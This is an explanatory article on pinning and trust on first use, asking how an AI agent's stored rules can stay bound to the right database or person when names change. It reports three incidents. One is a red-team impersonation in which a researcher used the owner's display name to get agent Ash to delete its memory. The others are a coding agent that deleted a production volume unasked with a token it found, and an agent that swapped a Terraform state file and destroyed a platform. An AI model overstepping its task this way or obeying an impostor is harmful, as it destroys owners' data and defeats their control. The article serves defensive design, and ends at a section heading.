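# Pinning and trust on first use: binding an AI agent's rules to objects by name and identifier

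## Names, identifiers and what a stored rule points at

Pinning is a computer security technique for detecting when a familiar name now refers to something else. A program stores the unique value that goes with a name, usually a cryptographic key, and compares it with the value it finds each time the name is used again. Engineers developed the technique for connections between computers, where an attacker might put his own machine behind a trusted address. People who use AI agents have a related problem. They give an agent standing rules about particular things, such as a database it must never delete or a supplier it may pay, and the agent may apply a rule months later, when the name in it belongs to something else.

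### How an agent comes to hold rules

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as answering questions. Definitions vary in their details. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, included only systems that do most tasks independently but leave critical decisions to a person, break a broad objective into smaller steps, and change things in the world through tools.

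The model only produces text. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, describes how that text turns into action. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the runtime (the ordinary program that surrounds the model) intercepts the request, runs the matching function, file operation or shell command, and adds the result to the context window, the text the model works from at its next step. This cycle repeats, so an agent told to cut storage costs could list a company's databases, pick the ones that look idle and delete them within a few turns, with nobody watching.

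Rules enter this loop by several routes. One is system instructions, the text that a developer or operator places ahead of any task. In programming work, these are often kept in a project file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Such files hold safety boundaries alongside style and workflow conventions, as *Memorix* notes, and the runtime inserts them in full before the loop starts. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that the text then stays in the prompt for the whole session, and that an agent can write the first version of the file itself after inspecting the project. The agent may therefore have chosen the words that identify a rule's object.

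Memory files carry notes over from earlier sessions. OpenClaw, the agent framework in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), keeps preferences, key decisions and lasting facts in a file called MEMORY.md. On every turn it loads that file and several others into the context window, by default truncating any file longer than 20,000 characters. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also writes itself notes based on its users' corrections. A user who types "leave prod-orders alone" once may therefore create a standing rule without opening a file.

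Anthropic states that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permission settings. These rules can allow an action, deny it or make the program ask first, and the program checks the deny rules before the others. Anthropic describes instruction files and memory notes, by contrast, as "context, not enforced configuration". An enforcement layer is ordinary program code outside the language model that checks each action before the runtime carries it out.

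Whichever route a rule takes, it ends up as text, so a string of characters has to stand for the database it applies to. An instruction file leaves the model to work out what the string refers to. An enforcement layer often compares characters, which is more predictable but also more brittle. In Claude Code, for example, a rule written with a model's short alias, "opus", does not match a call that uses the full model ID. Anthropic offers an audit of instruction files that checks, among other things, for references to files or commands that no longer exist. This will catch some stale rules, but if somebody has since given a name to a different database, a rule using that name would pass an existence check because the name still refers to a database that exists.

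### Name, identifier, binding

A name is a label people use for an object. They can change it, reuse it, or give it to several objects. An identifier, such as a database ID or a public key, is a value meant to stay with one object for its whole life and never pass to another. A binding is a recorded claim that a name and an identifier belong to the same object.

Suppose the rule is "do not delete the database prod-orders", and the cloud provider assigned that database the identifier db-7f3a at creation. The binding is the claim that the name prod-orders and the identifier db-7f3a refer to the same database. The rule as written does not record this binding.

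Real systems keep both a name and an identifier, though their vocabulary can mislead. *DBInstance*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, lists both fields for a database server. The user chooses the "DBInstanceIdentifier" and can change it, as AWS's *Renaming a DB instance* explains, so it is a name in the sense used here, despite what AWS calls it. Only the "DbiResourceId" is an identifier, because AWS assigns it, it never changes, and it is unique within a geographical region.

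The name "prod-orders" identifies exactly one database server today because AWS doesn't let two hold the same name at once. But a name can later refer to a different object. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, only one object of a given kind can hold a name at a time within one subdivision of the system, but after someone deletes that object, a new one can take the name. Kubernetes therefore also gives every object a UID, a generated string that no other object receives over the lifetime of the installation. Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs* says the UID is meant to distinguish between "historical occurrences of similar entities". OpenTelemetry's *Kubernetes*, part of a shared standard for labelling monitoring data, says an operator should always record the UID and may add the name because people find it easier to read.

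People find names easier to use than identifiers, both when they state rules and when they review them. Someone telling a colleague or an agent not to delete a database will rarely call it db-7f3a. A person reviewing a list of rules can see at a glance whether prod-orders belongs on it, but would probably not notice that db-7f3a had been mistyped as db-7f3e.

### When the name passes to somebody else

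*Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation*, by Srinivas Ananda Babu and Ram Kandaswamy of AWS, gives an example of the problem with identifying users only by name. An administrator creates the account j.doe for a new employee, John Doe, with policies that grant access by username. John leaves and the administrator deletes the account. Later Jane Doe joins, the administrator creates j.doe again, and the old policies give Jane access to everything John could reach. Their remedy is to write policies with the unique user ID that AWS assigns to each account. Jane's new account has a different ID from John's, so a policy that uses his ID gives her no access.

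Jane would not inherit access under every AWS policy. Some policies attach to a resource, such as a storage folder, and list the users who may access it. When an administrator saves such a policy with a particular user in it, AWS replaces the username with the user's unique ID. Jane would inherit access only from a policy that keeps the username as text. An agent's instruction file also keeps names as text, unless its author writes down something else.

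John's access was a permission, a rule that lets a person or an agent act on an object. The rule about prod-orders is a prohibition, which forbids an action. A permission that relies on a name does harm when a new object takes that name, as Jane did, while a prohibition that relies on a name stops protecting an object that is renamed. If prod-orders is renamed orders-main, an agent that follows its rule literally will find no rule about orders-main.

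### Four events that separate a name from an identifier

The table gives four events, each starting from the state in which prod-orders is db-7f3a. The other names and identifiers are invented.

| Event | Definition | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | New name, same identifier | orders-main is db-7f3a |
| Rebuild | Same name, new identifier | prod-orders is db-c218 |
| Swap | Two objects exchange names | prod-orders is db-91c4, and prod-orders-next, formerly the name of db-91c4, is db-7f3a |
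| Copy | New name, new identifier, same contents | prod-orders is still db-7f3a, and orders-restore is db-e05b |

Renaming an object is often harmless. In AWS, a renamed user keeps the same unique ID, and a renamed database keeps its resource ID. But the database's network address contains its name, so the address changes, and AWS warns of far-reaching effects for anything that still uses the old address. A stored rule that refers to the database by its old address would be affected too.

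In a rebuild, somebody deletes the object and creates another under the same name. According to AWS's *Limitations and considerations for Amazon RDS blue/green deployments*, the new database gets a new resource ID even if its name and its Amazon Resource Name, an address that is easy to mistake for an identifier, both match the old ones. Jane's account fits the same pattern, with an old username and a new ID. If John himself had come back after six months, the administrator would have produced that pattern too, but the old permissions might have been right. Comparing the name and the ID shows that something changed, but not whether the new object is a continuation of the old one.

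An identifier can also stay the same when the object it stands for is replaced. Kubernetes keeps a record, with its own UID, for each physical machine it uses. If someone replaces the machine under the same name and leaves the record in place, Kubernetes treats the new machine as the old one, because the UID belongs to the record and not to the machine.

Pure swaps are probably rare, but a similar change is routine. In a "blue/green deployment", an operator runs a second database (green) alongside the live one (blue), typically to prepare an upgrade, and then switches over. AWS makes the switch by renaming both databases, so mydb-green-abc123 becomes mydb and the former mydb becomes mydb-old1. The old database gets a new name rather than the green one's, but the effect on a rule about prod-orders is much the same. After the switch, prod-orders refers to a different database, and db-7f3a is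 still running under the name prod-orders-old1.

A copy typically comes from a backup. According to AWS's *Restoring to a DB instance*, a user cannot restore a snapshot into an existing database server; the restore always creates a new one, which the user names. Neither the name nor the identifier bound to the rule for prod-orders therefore matches the copy. This is acceptable if the rule exists to prevent data loss, because deleting the copy loses nothing as long as the original survives. But a rule such as "do not show the contents of prod-orders to outsiders" needs to cover the copy too, since it holds the same customer records.

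Operators also combine these events. AWS's *RestoreDBInstanceFromDBSnapshot* describes how to replace a database with its own backup by renaming the original and then restoring the snapshot under the old name. Anyone who checks only the name prod-orders before and after will see a rebuild, although the original still exists.

### This database, or whichever database is in production

Operators move names around like this on purpose. AWS explains that giving the replacement the old name avoids changing any application code that refers to the database. The web shop's software connects to prod-orders and should reach whichever database currently fills that role.

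A rule that names an object may be about an individual ("this database, whatever anyone calls it") or a role ("whichever database is in production"). "Do not delete the database prod-orders" can be read either way. When someone writes the rule, both readings refer to the same database, so the writer has no reason to specify which one they mean.

Suppose an upgrade then happens through an AWS switchover. The name prod-orders now belongs to db-91c4, the live database, and db-7f3a has been renamed prod-orders-old1. An agent gets the task of cleaning up what the upgrade left behind.

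If a lawyer wrote the rule because a court case obliges the company to preserve that database exactly as it stood, the rule is about an individual database, and the agent must leave prod-orders-old1 alone even if it looks left over. If the operations manager wrote it because the shop stops selling when its live database disappears, the rule is about a role. The agent may then delete prod-orders-old1 as asked, but it must now protect db-91c4, which may not have existed when the manager wrote the rule.

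A record that holds only the name meets the operations manager's need but not the lawyer's. Storing only the identifier protects db-7f3a, as the lawyer wanted, but leaves the live database open to deletion. The advice to use unique IDs is therefore incomplete. It suits rules about individuals such as j.doe, and access rules for a named employee are nearly always of that kind. For rules about roles, it creates extra work. After a switchover, AWS advises operators who wrote resource IDs into their access policies to add the IDs of the new production databases where necessary.

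Some AWS features follow a database's name, and others follow its resource ID. Metrics and events that AWS associates with the name carry over to the next database that takes it. Performance Insights is a monitoring tool whose programming interface identifies databases by resource ID. After a switchover, it shows a database under the familiar name but without the data from before the switchover. Each choice seems reasonable for its purpose. A stored rule also needs to specify whether it applies to the name or the identifier, but rules written as sentences in an instruction file rarely do.

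### Trust on first use, and the question for agents

Under trust on first use (TOFU), a program accepts and stores the first identifier it receives for a name, and treats any different later identifier for that name as untrusted. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, ties machine names to keys this way.

An agent could use the same method. When it first receives the rule about prod-orders, it would look up the database and record both its name, prod-orders, and its identifier, db-7f3a. Before each deletion, the agent, or preferably an enforcement layer, would compare the target with that record. If both values match, the rule clearly applies. If only one matches, the agent would stop and ask a human to decide, since the human may know whether the rule was about this database or about whichever one is in production.

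## Cases in which an agent mistook which object it was dealing with

Three incidents from early 2026 show agents acting without a reliable record of that kind. One agent identified its owner by name alone and had no user ID to check the name against. Another sent a deletion command with a valid identifier without establishing what the identifier belonged to. The third had a file of apparently correct bindings, but it was the wrong file for the task, and the agent destroyed a course platform as a result.

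### An impostor under the owner's name

In the *Agents of Chaos* study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail, mostly talking to them on Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and kept administrative control of it. A Discord account has a display name, which the user can change, and a user ID, which stays the same and so serves as the account's identifier.

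One of the agents, Ash, ran on the language model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, who had no authority over Ash, kept asking it for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash still refused, because the researcher's user ID had not changed.

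The researcher, still appearing as Chris, then opened a private channel with Ash. The text of the first channel did not carry over, so Ash had no record of the earlier refusals or the user ID it had flagged. This time it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages. The researcher got Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. According to the paper's summary of the case, Ash also complied with a request to shut down the system, but according to the screenshot's caption, it only began preparing to do so.

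Ash was in effect following a permission, "do what Chris asks", and in the private channel it could identify Chris only by name. In the first channel, the conversation had served as a temporary record of messages from one user ID under two display names. The caption for that exchange says Ash kept track of user IDs within the channel, which suggests that it recognised the researcher's ID rather than comparing it with Chris's. If so, an impostor with an unfamiliar account might have deceived Ash in the first channel too.

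*Agents of Chaos* proposes writing the owner's user ID beside the display name in the agent's system instructions. This creates a paired record, a stored rule target that holds both the name and the identifier. The agent would have this record in every new channel, regardless of what it had seen before. The paper calls this only a partial mitigation because it depends on the platform. An agent that also deals with its owner by email and through other services would need an identifier for each, and some may not offer one that is both stable and verifiable.

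A Discord ID shows only which account sent a message, so checking it would not have helped if somebody had stolen Chris's account. Ash could also edit its own instruction files, so an ID stored in them could have been changed.

### A volume identifier that nobody had checked

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of the company's database in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the company was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database ran on Railway, a cloud provider, in a unit of storage that Railway calls a volume.

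The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume. This required an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage.

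The agent then sent Railway a single command, volumeDelete, with a volume ID beginning 3d2c42fb. That volume held the production database that customers were using. Railway's system carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the whole thing took nine seconds.

The identifier worked as intended. It picked out one volume, which Railway deleted. But the agent had no verified link between 3d2c42fb and anything a person would recognise, such as "the production database of PocketOS", and the command contained no name that Railway's software could have compared with the ID. Even somebody watching the command might not have objected, because an ID like 3d2c42fb looks much the same whether it belongs to staging or production.

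When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether environments shared the volume ID. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) interpreted the reply as meaning that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong. But a language model generates such an explanation as it generates any other text, from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and an unhappy customer. The explanation may be accurate, but it is not a record of the reasoning that produced the command. The command itself and what it deleted are firmer evidence.

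Even taken at face value, the reply doesn't show whether the agent attached the ID to the wrong volume or had the right volume and missed that production used it too. In either case, a stored record binding "production database" to 3d2c42fb, with a rule against deleting it, would have matched on the identifier.

PocketOS's agent seems to have had no such rule. The rule it quoted in its reply forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover a request to a cloud provider, and it did not mention any particular object. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes the agent as ignoring an instruction against destructive commands, which is broader than the rule the agent quoted.

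Accounts differ on the date of the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April but calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon", on a Friday, one day after an announcement Railway made on 23 April. That gives Friday 24 April, which is also the date in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*.

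Railway later recovered the data. When Crane posted, he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, which he could not see. Its chief executive told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Railway's account agrees. Chandler's article of 4 May still mentions significant gaps in the data, which seems to reflect Crane's original post.

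Railway has since changed the command the agent used. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions through the API (the interface programs use to send Railway commands) now wait 48 hours before they become final, as deletions through its website already did. The delay gives people two days to notice a mistaken target, but does not itself detect one.

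### A file of bindings, first missing and then replaced

In February 2026, the AI agent Claude Code was operating HashiCorp's Terraform tool when it destroyed the platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

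Terraform manages cloud infrastructure from text files. The user writes a configuration that names each server, database and network they want, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes real objects to match. To do this, it needs a record of which real object each name refers to, which it keeps in a state file. HashiCorp's *State* describes storing this record as the file's primary purpose.

HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server named "foo" in the configuration, with the ID i-abcd1234 in the cloud. Without the state file, foo is still in the configuration and i-abcd1234 is still in the cloud, but Terraform has no record connecting them. The file is stored by default on the user's computer as terraform.tfstate, according to an older version of HashiCorp's page.

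Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS. He decided to add it to his existing Terraform setup for the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping the two separate, but he overruled it. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February he had the agent run Terraform. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

Terraform had no bindings, so it treated every name in the configuration as a resource that did not exist yet and began creating it. When Grigorev asked about the long list of new resources, the agent replied that, according to Terraform, nothing existed. He cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

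He then told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and which were production, and to delete only the new ones. While it worked, he fetched an archive of his Terraform folder, including the state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which contained the bindings for the course platform.

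The agent then said that it could not finish the job with the AWS tool and would run "terraform destroy", a command that deletes the objects listed in the state file. It argued that removing the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner because Terraform had created them. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead. The command deleted the production database along with the network, load balancers and servers around it. AWS's automated snapshots of the database disappeared too.

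AWS staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded his support contract to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

On the first run, the bindings were missing, which produced clutter but no loss. On the second run, as far as Grigorev's account shows, the older file correctly paired each name with the identifier of its production object. A program that checked names and identifiers against that file would have found that both matched and allowed the deletion.

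The agent mistook one group of objects for another. The phrase "the resources that Terraform created" meant the duplicates until the agent replaced the new state file with the old one, after which the phrase meant the course platform. To catch this, a check would have had to compare the objects Terraform was about to delete with a separate list of production identifiers, kept where the agent could not replace it. Grigorev had asked the agent to make roughly that list an hour earlier, but only to guide the agent's own clean-up.

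### How much the missing binding explains

The Ash case is the clearest of these, because the researcher only had to use someone else's name in a new channel. The two deletions each had several causes, and a better record of which object was which might not have been the easiest way to prevent either.

A token that worked only in staging would probably have kept the PocketOS agent away from a production volume, whatever the agent had assumed about the ID. Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have got one. Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, lists narrower kinds, including one that applies to a single project and can be restricted to one environment. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both men had a reason to put the blame elsewhere, and Crane had already contacted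 lawyers when he published his post.

Both founders lost backups along with their data, so neither could have restored recent data without help. Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups in the volume they were meant to protect, and DataTalks.Club's snapshots disappeared with its database.

Nobody reviewed the decisive commands, either. Grigorev's timeline mentions "auto-approve", an option that skips Terraform's request for confirmation. Anyone who read the list of objects Terraform was about to delete would probably have spotted the production database. Grigorev blames himself for the lack of review, and now has agents prepare plans but runs every command himself. He has also moved the state file to shared storage and switched on deletion protection, which blocks the deletion of a database until somebody turns the protection off. Deletion protection would have stopped this command without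 any comparison of names and identifiers.

We can't estimate from these cases how often agents pick the wrong object. Researchers set out to fool Ash, and the two companies' stories became public because the damage was so severe. Nobody has counted the deletions over the same months in which agents picked the right object, or the mistaken ones that did too little harm to write about. Chandler cites a tally by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 698 cases, between October 2025 and March 2026, in which AI systems took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That category is much broader, and a count of incidents alone doesn't show how frequently agents make such mistakes.

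### Experiments that come close

Researchers could measure the rate of such mistakes by giving agents a standing rule about an object, renaming or replacing the object, and counting how often the agents then act on the wrong one. No published study appears to have done exactly this, though two from November 2026 come close.

In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on sequences of tasks in 18 simulated applications. The agents could save notes from one task to the next. At certain points the researchers changed something, such as a resource's location or identifier, without announcing it, and then examined the agents' work and notes. After the first task that a change affected, even the best model had correctly recorded only about 38% of the updates it needed.

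Task scores were also much lower on the first tasks after a change. Kimi K3 averaged 39 out of 100 on those tasks, compared with 74 over all tasks. The two averages cover different tasks, so the change may not account for the whole gap. Many models updated their notes over the following tasks, which would be too late if the first affected task were a deletion.

These results make it hard to rely on an agent to keep its own notes about objects current. They are weaker evidence about mistaken identity, because the main scores combine changed identifiers with changed rules, permissions and other things, and an agent could score low by failing to find an object as well as by acting on the wrong one.

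In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly study agents that act on the wrong target. They gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, in a system that held either one or two reservations under that name. When there were two, the agent should have asked which one the user meant, since the action was irreversible. The agents' behavior depended heavily on what the search tool returned. The table shows how often 36 agents built on earlier models went ahead.

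| Matching records | What the search returned | Runs in which the agents acted |
|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% |
| Two | Both records | 20% |

The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted when the search results listed the second record or included it in a count. When the search returned only the first record, with no hint of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs and did no better than the other models.

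Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and zip code to an existing test of customer-service agents. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, the earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then tried a lookup that also required the customer's street and returned an account only if it matched. With this lookup, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had when there was only one such customer, provided the user knew the street and told the truth. The street served a similar purpose to an identifier, though it isn't one, because the lookup could check it in addition to the name.

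In these tests, two objects shared a name at the same time, whereas a rename or rebuild passes a name from one object to another. Part of the argument still seems to carry over. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one or two records match, the agent, however capable, will act before asking a question equally often in both cases.

An agent whose rule mentions only the name prod-orders may not notice when an upgrade gives that name to a different database. If the name moves from db-7f3a to db-91c4, a lookup still returns one healthy database called prod-orders. The agent has no earlier ID to compare with the new one, so even a more careful model could not detect the change unless a creation date or log revealed it. An agent that had recorded db-7f3a could detect it by comparing the two IDs.

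## How SSH ties a host name to a key

SSH (Secure Shell) makes this kind of comparison every time someone logs in to a remote computer. It is a protocol, a set of rules two programs follow when they communicate, for running commands on remote computers over networks where outsiders may be able to read or alter the traffic. An administrator who types "ssh cvs.example.net" on her laptop gets a command line on the machine of that name, and SSH encrypts everything she types there before it crosses the network.

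Encryption doesn't help if the wrong machine is at the other end. An attacker who controls part of the network, or who can falsify the directory that turns names into network addresses, can make his own machine answer to cvs.example.net. If the administrator then types her password, the attacker gets it. The client, the SSH program on her laptop, therefore has to check which machine it has reached before she logs in.

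### How a server proves that it holds a key

Each SSH server has a host key, which is a pair of keys. The server keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to anyone who connects. It can sign data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

At the start of a connection, the client and the server exchange values based on fresh random numbers, and each computes the same session key from them. The server signs a summary of this exchange with its private host key. If the signature is valid, the client knows that the other party to the exchange holds the private key. An attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier connection, because that connection used different random numbers.

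The attacker can easily get the server's public key, since the server hands it out. But *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), the overview document of the SSH standard, points out that he can't produce the signature if he presents that key as his own. He could pass every message along unchanged, including the real signature, but then only the laptop and the server would have the session key, and he couldn't read the traffic. To read it, he has to offer the laptop a key of his own while posing as the administrator in a second connection to the real server. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack. His signature will be valid for his own key, so the client can detect the attack only if it already has a record of which key belongs to cvs.example.net.

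The SSH standard allows several machines to share a host key, and one machine may have several host keys for different algorithms. A signature therefore proves that the other end holds a certain private key, but it identifies a single machine only if administrators have kept that key on one machine.

### The fingerprint

Public keys are too long to compare comfortably by eye. A line containing one typically runs to hundreds of characters, according to OpenBSD's manual page for *sshd*, the server program in OpenSSH (the most widely used version of SSH). The client therefore shows a fingerprint, a short hash of the key. A hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, and with a good one, nobody can feasibly construct a second key with the same fingerprint.

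OpenSSH computes fingerprints with the hash function SHA-256 by default, as *Checking SSH host keys and their fingerprints* (2023) explains. The result is 43 characters long and looks like this:

```
SHA256:Ee41bYUsblt5XdmT+n/3DCoqq3zOkZkMl6CYLXSh1h8
```

A key's fingerprint is short enough to read out over the telephone, which Ylonen and Lonvick suggest as one way to check a key, but comparing fingerprints is still tedious. IBM's *Host key checking* describes an option that draws each fingerprint as a small picture in text characters, so a user who knows the usual picture may notice when it changes.

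### What the client does with the key

OpenSSH stores the keys it knows in files called known_hosts. An administrator can prepare one for everybody on a computer, and the client maintains another for each user. OpenBSD gives this sample line, with the key shortened:

```
cvs.example.net,192.0.2.10 ssh-rsa AAAA1234.....=
```

The first field lists the names that go with the key, here a host name and a network address. The key type and then the public key follow. The line is a binding, and the key in it is called a pin.

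With OpenSSH's default settings, a connection to cvs.example.net goes as follows.

1. The client receives the server's public key and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, the client ends the connection.
2. The client looks up cvs.example.net in the known_hosts files.
3. If it finds no entry, it shows the fingerprint and asks the user whether to continue. If she agrees, it stores the name with the key and connects. She can also paste in a fingerprint that she got from somewhere else, and the client will compare the two for her.
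4. If it finds an entry with the same key, it connects without asking anything.
5. If it finds only a different key, it prints a warning and refuses to connect.

Details vary among SSH programs. The first-contact message shown in PuTTY's *Verifying the host key (SSH only)* has a "Connect Once" button, which lets the user connect without storing the key. The message is also blunter than OpenSSH's, stating that users have "no guarantee" that the server is the computer they think it is.

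The warning in step 5, as Oracle reproduces it, states in capitals that the remote host's identification has changed and that "SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY" may be the explanation, but also that the host key may simply have been changed. The client can't determine which is true, because a new key looks the same whether an attacker or an administrator generated it. A user who is certain that the new key is genuine can delete the old entry with "ssh-keygen -R", as Oracle's *Working With known_hosts* explains. The client then has no entry for that name, so it treats the next connection as a first contact.

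By default, the client looks up the name exactly as the user typed it. If she types "cvs" instead of "cvs.example.net", it may find nothing and prompt her to confirm the key of a server she has used for years. She can also end up with two keys under one short name if she works for two organisations that each call a machine "cvs". OpenSSH accepts either key, so the machine at one organisation could pass for the one at the other. OpenBSD permits such duplicate entries but recommends against them.

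### Strict and lenient settings

The StrictHostKeyChecking setting controls what the client does when it finds no entry for a host or a different key. The table follows the client manual published by Arch Linux.

| Setting | No entry for the name | A different key on record |
|---|---|---|
| yes | Refuses, so the user must add the key by hand | Refuses |
| ask (the default) | Shows the fingerprint and asks | Refuses |
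| accept-new | Stores the key and connects | Refuses |
| no, or off | Stores the key and connects | Connects, with some restrictions |

The "ask" and "accept-new" settings are both forms of trust on first use, and differ only in that "ask" gives a person the chance to reject the first key. With "yes", the client trusts only keys that someone has deliberately entered, which is safer but a lot of work for anyone who often connects to new machines.

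With "no", the client connects even when the key has changed. IBM notes that the client then disables password login, so the user can't give her password to an impostor. She may still be able to log in with her own key pair, which is less dangerous because her signature is tied to that one session and an attacker can't replay it to the real server. He could still imitate that server and record whatever she types after logging in.

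Ylonen and Lonvick wrote that programs should not normally accept an unchecked first key by default, because this leaves the user open to a man-in-the-middle attack. They kept the option because in 2006 no widely used system existed for distributing host keys in advance, and the standard's working group thought that people would not adopt a security tool that was hard to use. Even an unchecked connection protects against an attacker who only listens, and the older tools that SSH replaced, such as telnet, offered much less protection. Ylonen and Lonvick presented the option as an arrangement for a transition period. Nearly twenty years later, OpenSSH still prompts the user about an unknown key by default and saves the answer.

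### Continuity with the first server

Suppose the laptop stored a key when the administrator first connected to cvs.example.net. From then on, unless she changes the entry or chooses the "no" setting, the client will connect under that name only if the other end can sign with the matching private key. She can therefore be confident that the other end holds the same private key as the machine she first reached, but the client never checks whether that machine was the right one.

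If no attacker intercepted the first connection, the laptop stored the real server's key. An attacker who later gets between the laptop and the server has to offer his own key, which the client refuses. He can avoid detection only by stealing the server's private key, which would let him produce valid signatures.

If an attacker intercepted the laptop's first connection, the laptop stored his key under the server's name. He can read every session as long as he relays it to the real server so that everything seems to work. But he has to intercept every later connection too, because the first time the laptop reaches the real server directly, the server will present a key that differs from the stored one, and the client will refuse to connect.

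How hard it is for the attacker to stay in place depends on where he intercepts the connection. If he runs a fake wireless network in a hotel, he loses his position when the administrator goes home, and her next login attempt will set off the warning. But if he controls her company's internet connection, he may be able to stay in place for months.

The warning is misleading in the hotel case. It appears when the laptop first reaches the real server, and it suggests that somebody could be eavesdropping at that moment, when the eavesdropping has just stopped. If the administrator concludes that her home connection is unsafe and goes back to the hotel network, the client will accept the attacker's key without a warning. The warning also comes too late to protect her password if she typed it in the first session, and an attacker who already has it may not care whether she finds out.

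The guarantee also depends on the known_hosts file surviving. If the user loses it, every server becomes unknown again, much as every resource looked new to Terraform when Grigorev ran it without his state file. With the "ask" setting, the client would at least ask her to confirm servers she had used before. With "accept-new", it would silently store whatever keys it received. An AI agent that starts each task on a fresh virtual machine, with no known_hosts file carried over, has this problem every time, because it has no earlier keys to compare against.

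### A new key under an old name, and an old key under a new name

If a known host name comes with a new key, as after a rebuild, the OpenSSH client refuses to connect. If a known key comes with a new name, as after a rename, the client finds no entry for the name and follows the first-contact procedure, at most adding a note that the key is already known under another name.

For a long time it didn't do even that. Oskari Saarenmaa proposed such a note in December 2012, for users who connect to machines with several names or changing addresses. When another developer asked whether this might expose people to a man-in-the-middle attack, Saarenmaa (2013), in *[PATCH] hostfile*, replied that his code only printed the matching entries and neither accepted nor rejected anything. He thought the most likely reason for two names to share a key was that an administrator had deliberately installed it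 on several machines. He also mentioned two other possible reasons, a break-in and a fault in Debian's version of the OpenSSL cryptography library. The fault had given unrelated machines identical keys, and he thought a note like his would have exposed it sooner.

In November 2020 the developer Damien Miller, writing as djm (2020) in *upstream*, added the note to OpenSSH's client. Below the fingerprint, the client now lists up to eight other names under which it has stored the same key. OpenSSH can store host names as hashes, so that a thief who copies the file can't see which machines the user connects to. The client can't turn these hashes back into names either, so it prints "[hashed name]" and a line number instead. In Miller's code the note appears only with the "ask" setting. A client set to "accept-new" stores the key under the new name without showing that it already has the key under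 another.

This difference in treatment makes sense for logging in. The administrator asked for a machine by name, and the main danger is that an impostor has taken over that name. It is mildly reassuring if the machine at a new name can sign with a key she already trusts. Refusing the connection would also be a nuisance, since the standard allows machines to share keys.

OpenSSH's client also used to check the server's network address against known_hosts by default, as well as its name. It could then warn that the key for the name had changed while the key for the address had not. A comment by josh (2021), in *OpenSSH 8.5 released*, quotes the release notes, which explain that the developers turned this default off because they thought it brought "insignificant benefits" and made it much harder to replace keys, especially where many servers share a set of addresses. Addresses often change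 hands for innocent reasons, so a mismatch was weak evidence of an attack.

There is one case in which OpenSSH searches by key and ignores the name. If somebody steals a server's private key, an administrator can add a line like this one from the OpenBSD manual:

```
@revoked * ssh-rsa AAAAB5W...
```

The asterisk stands for any name, so the client will refuse this key from any host. The rule is attached to an identifier, the key, and renaming the machine doesn't get around it. An administrator can also keep a separate file of revoked keys. If the client is set to use such a file and can't read it, it refuses every server. Stopping the action when the check itself breaks is called failing closed.

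### What an agent's rules can borrow from SSH

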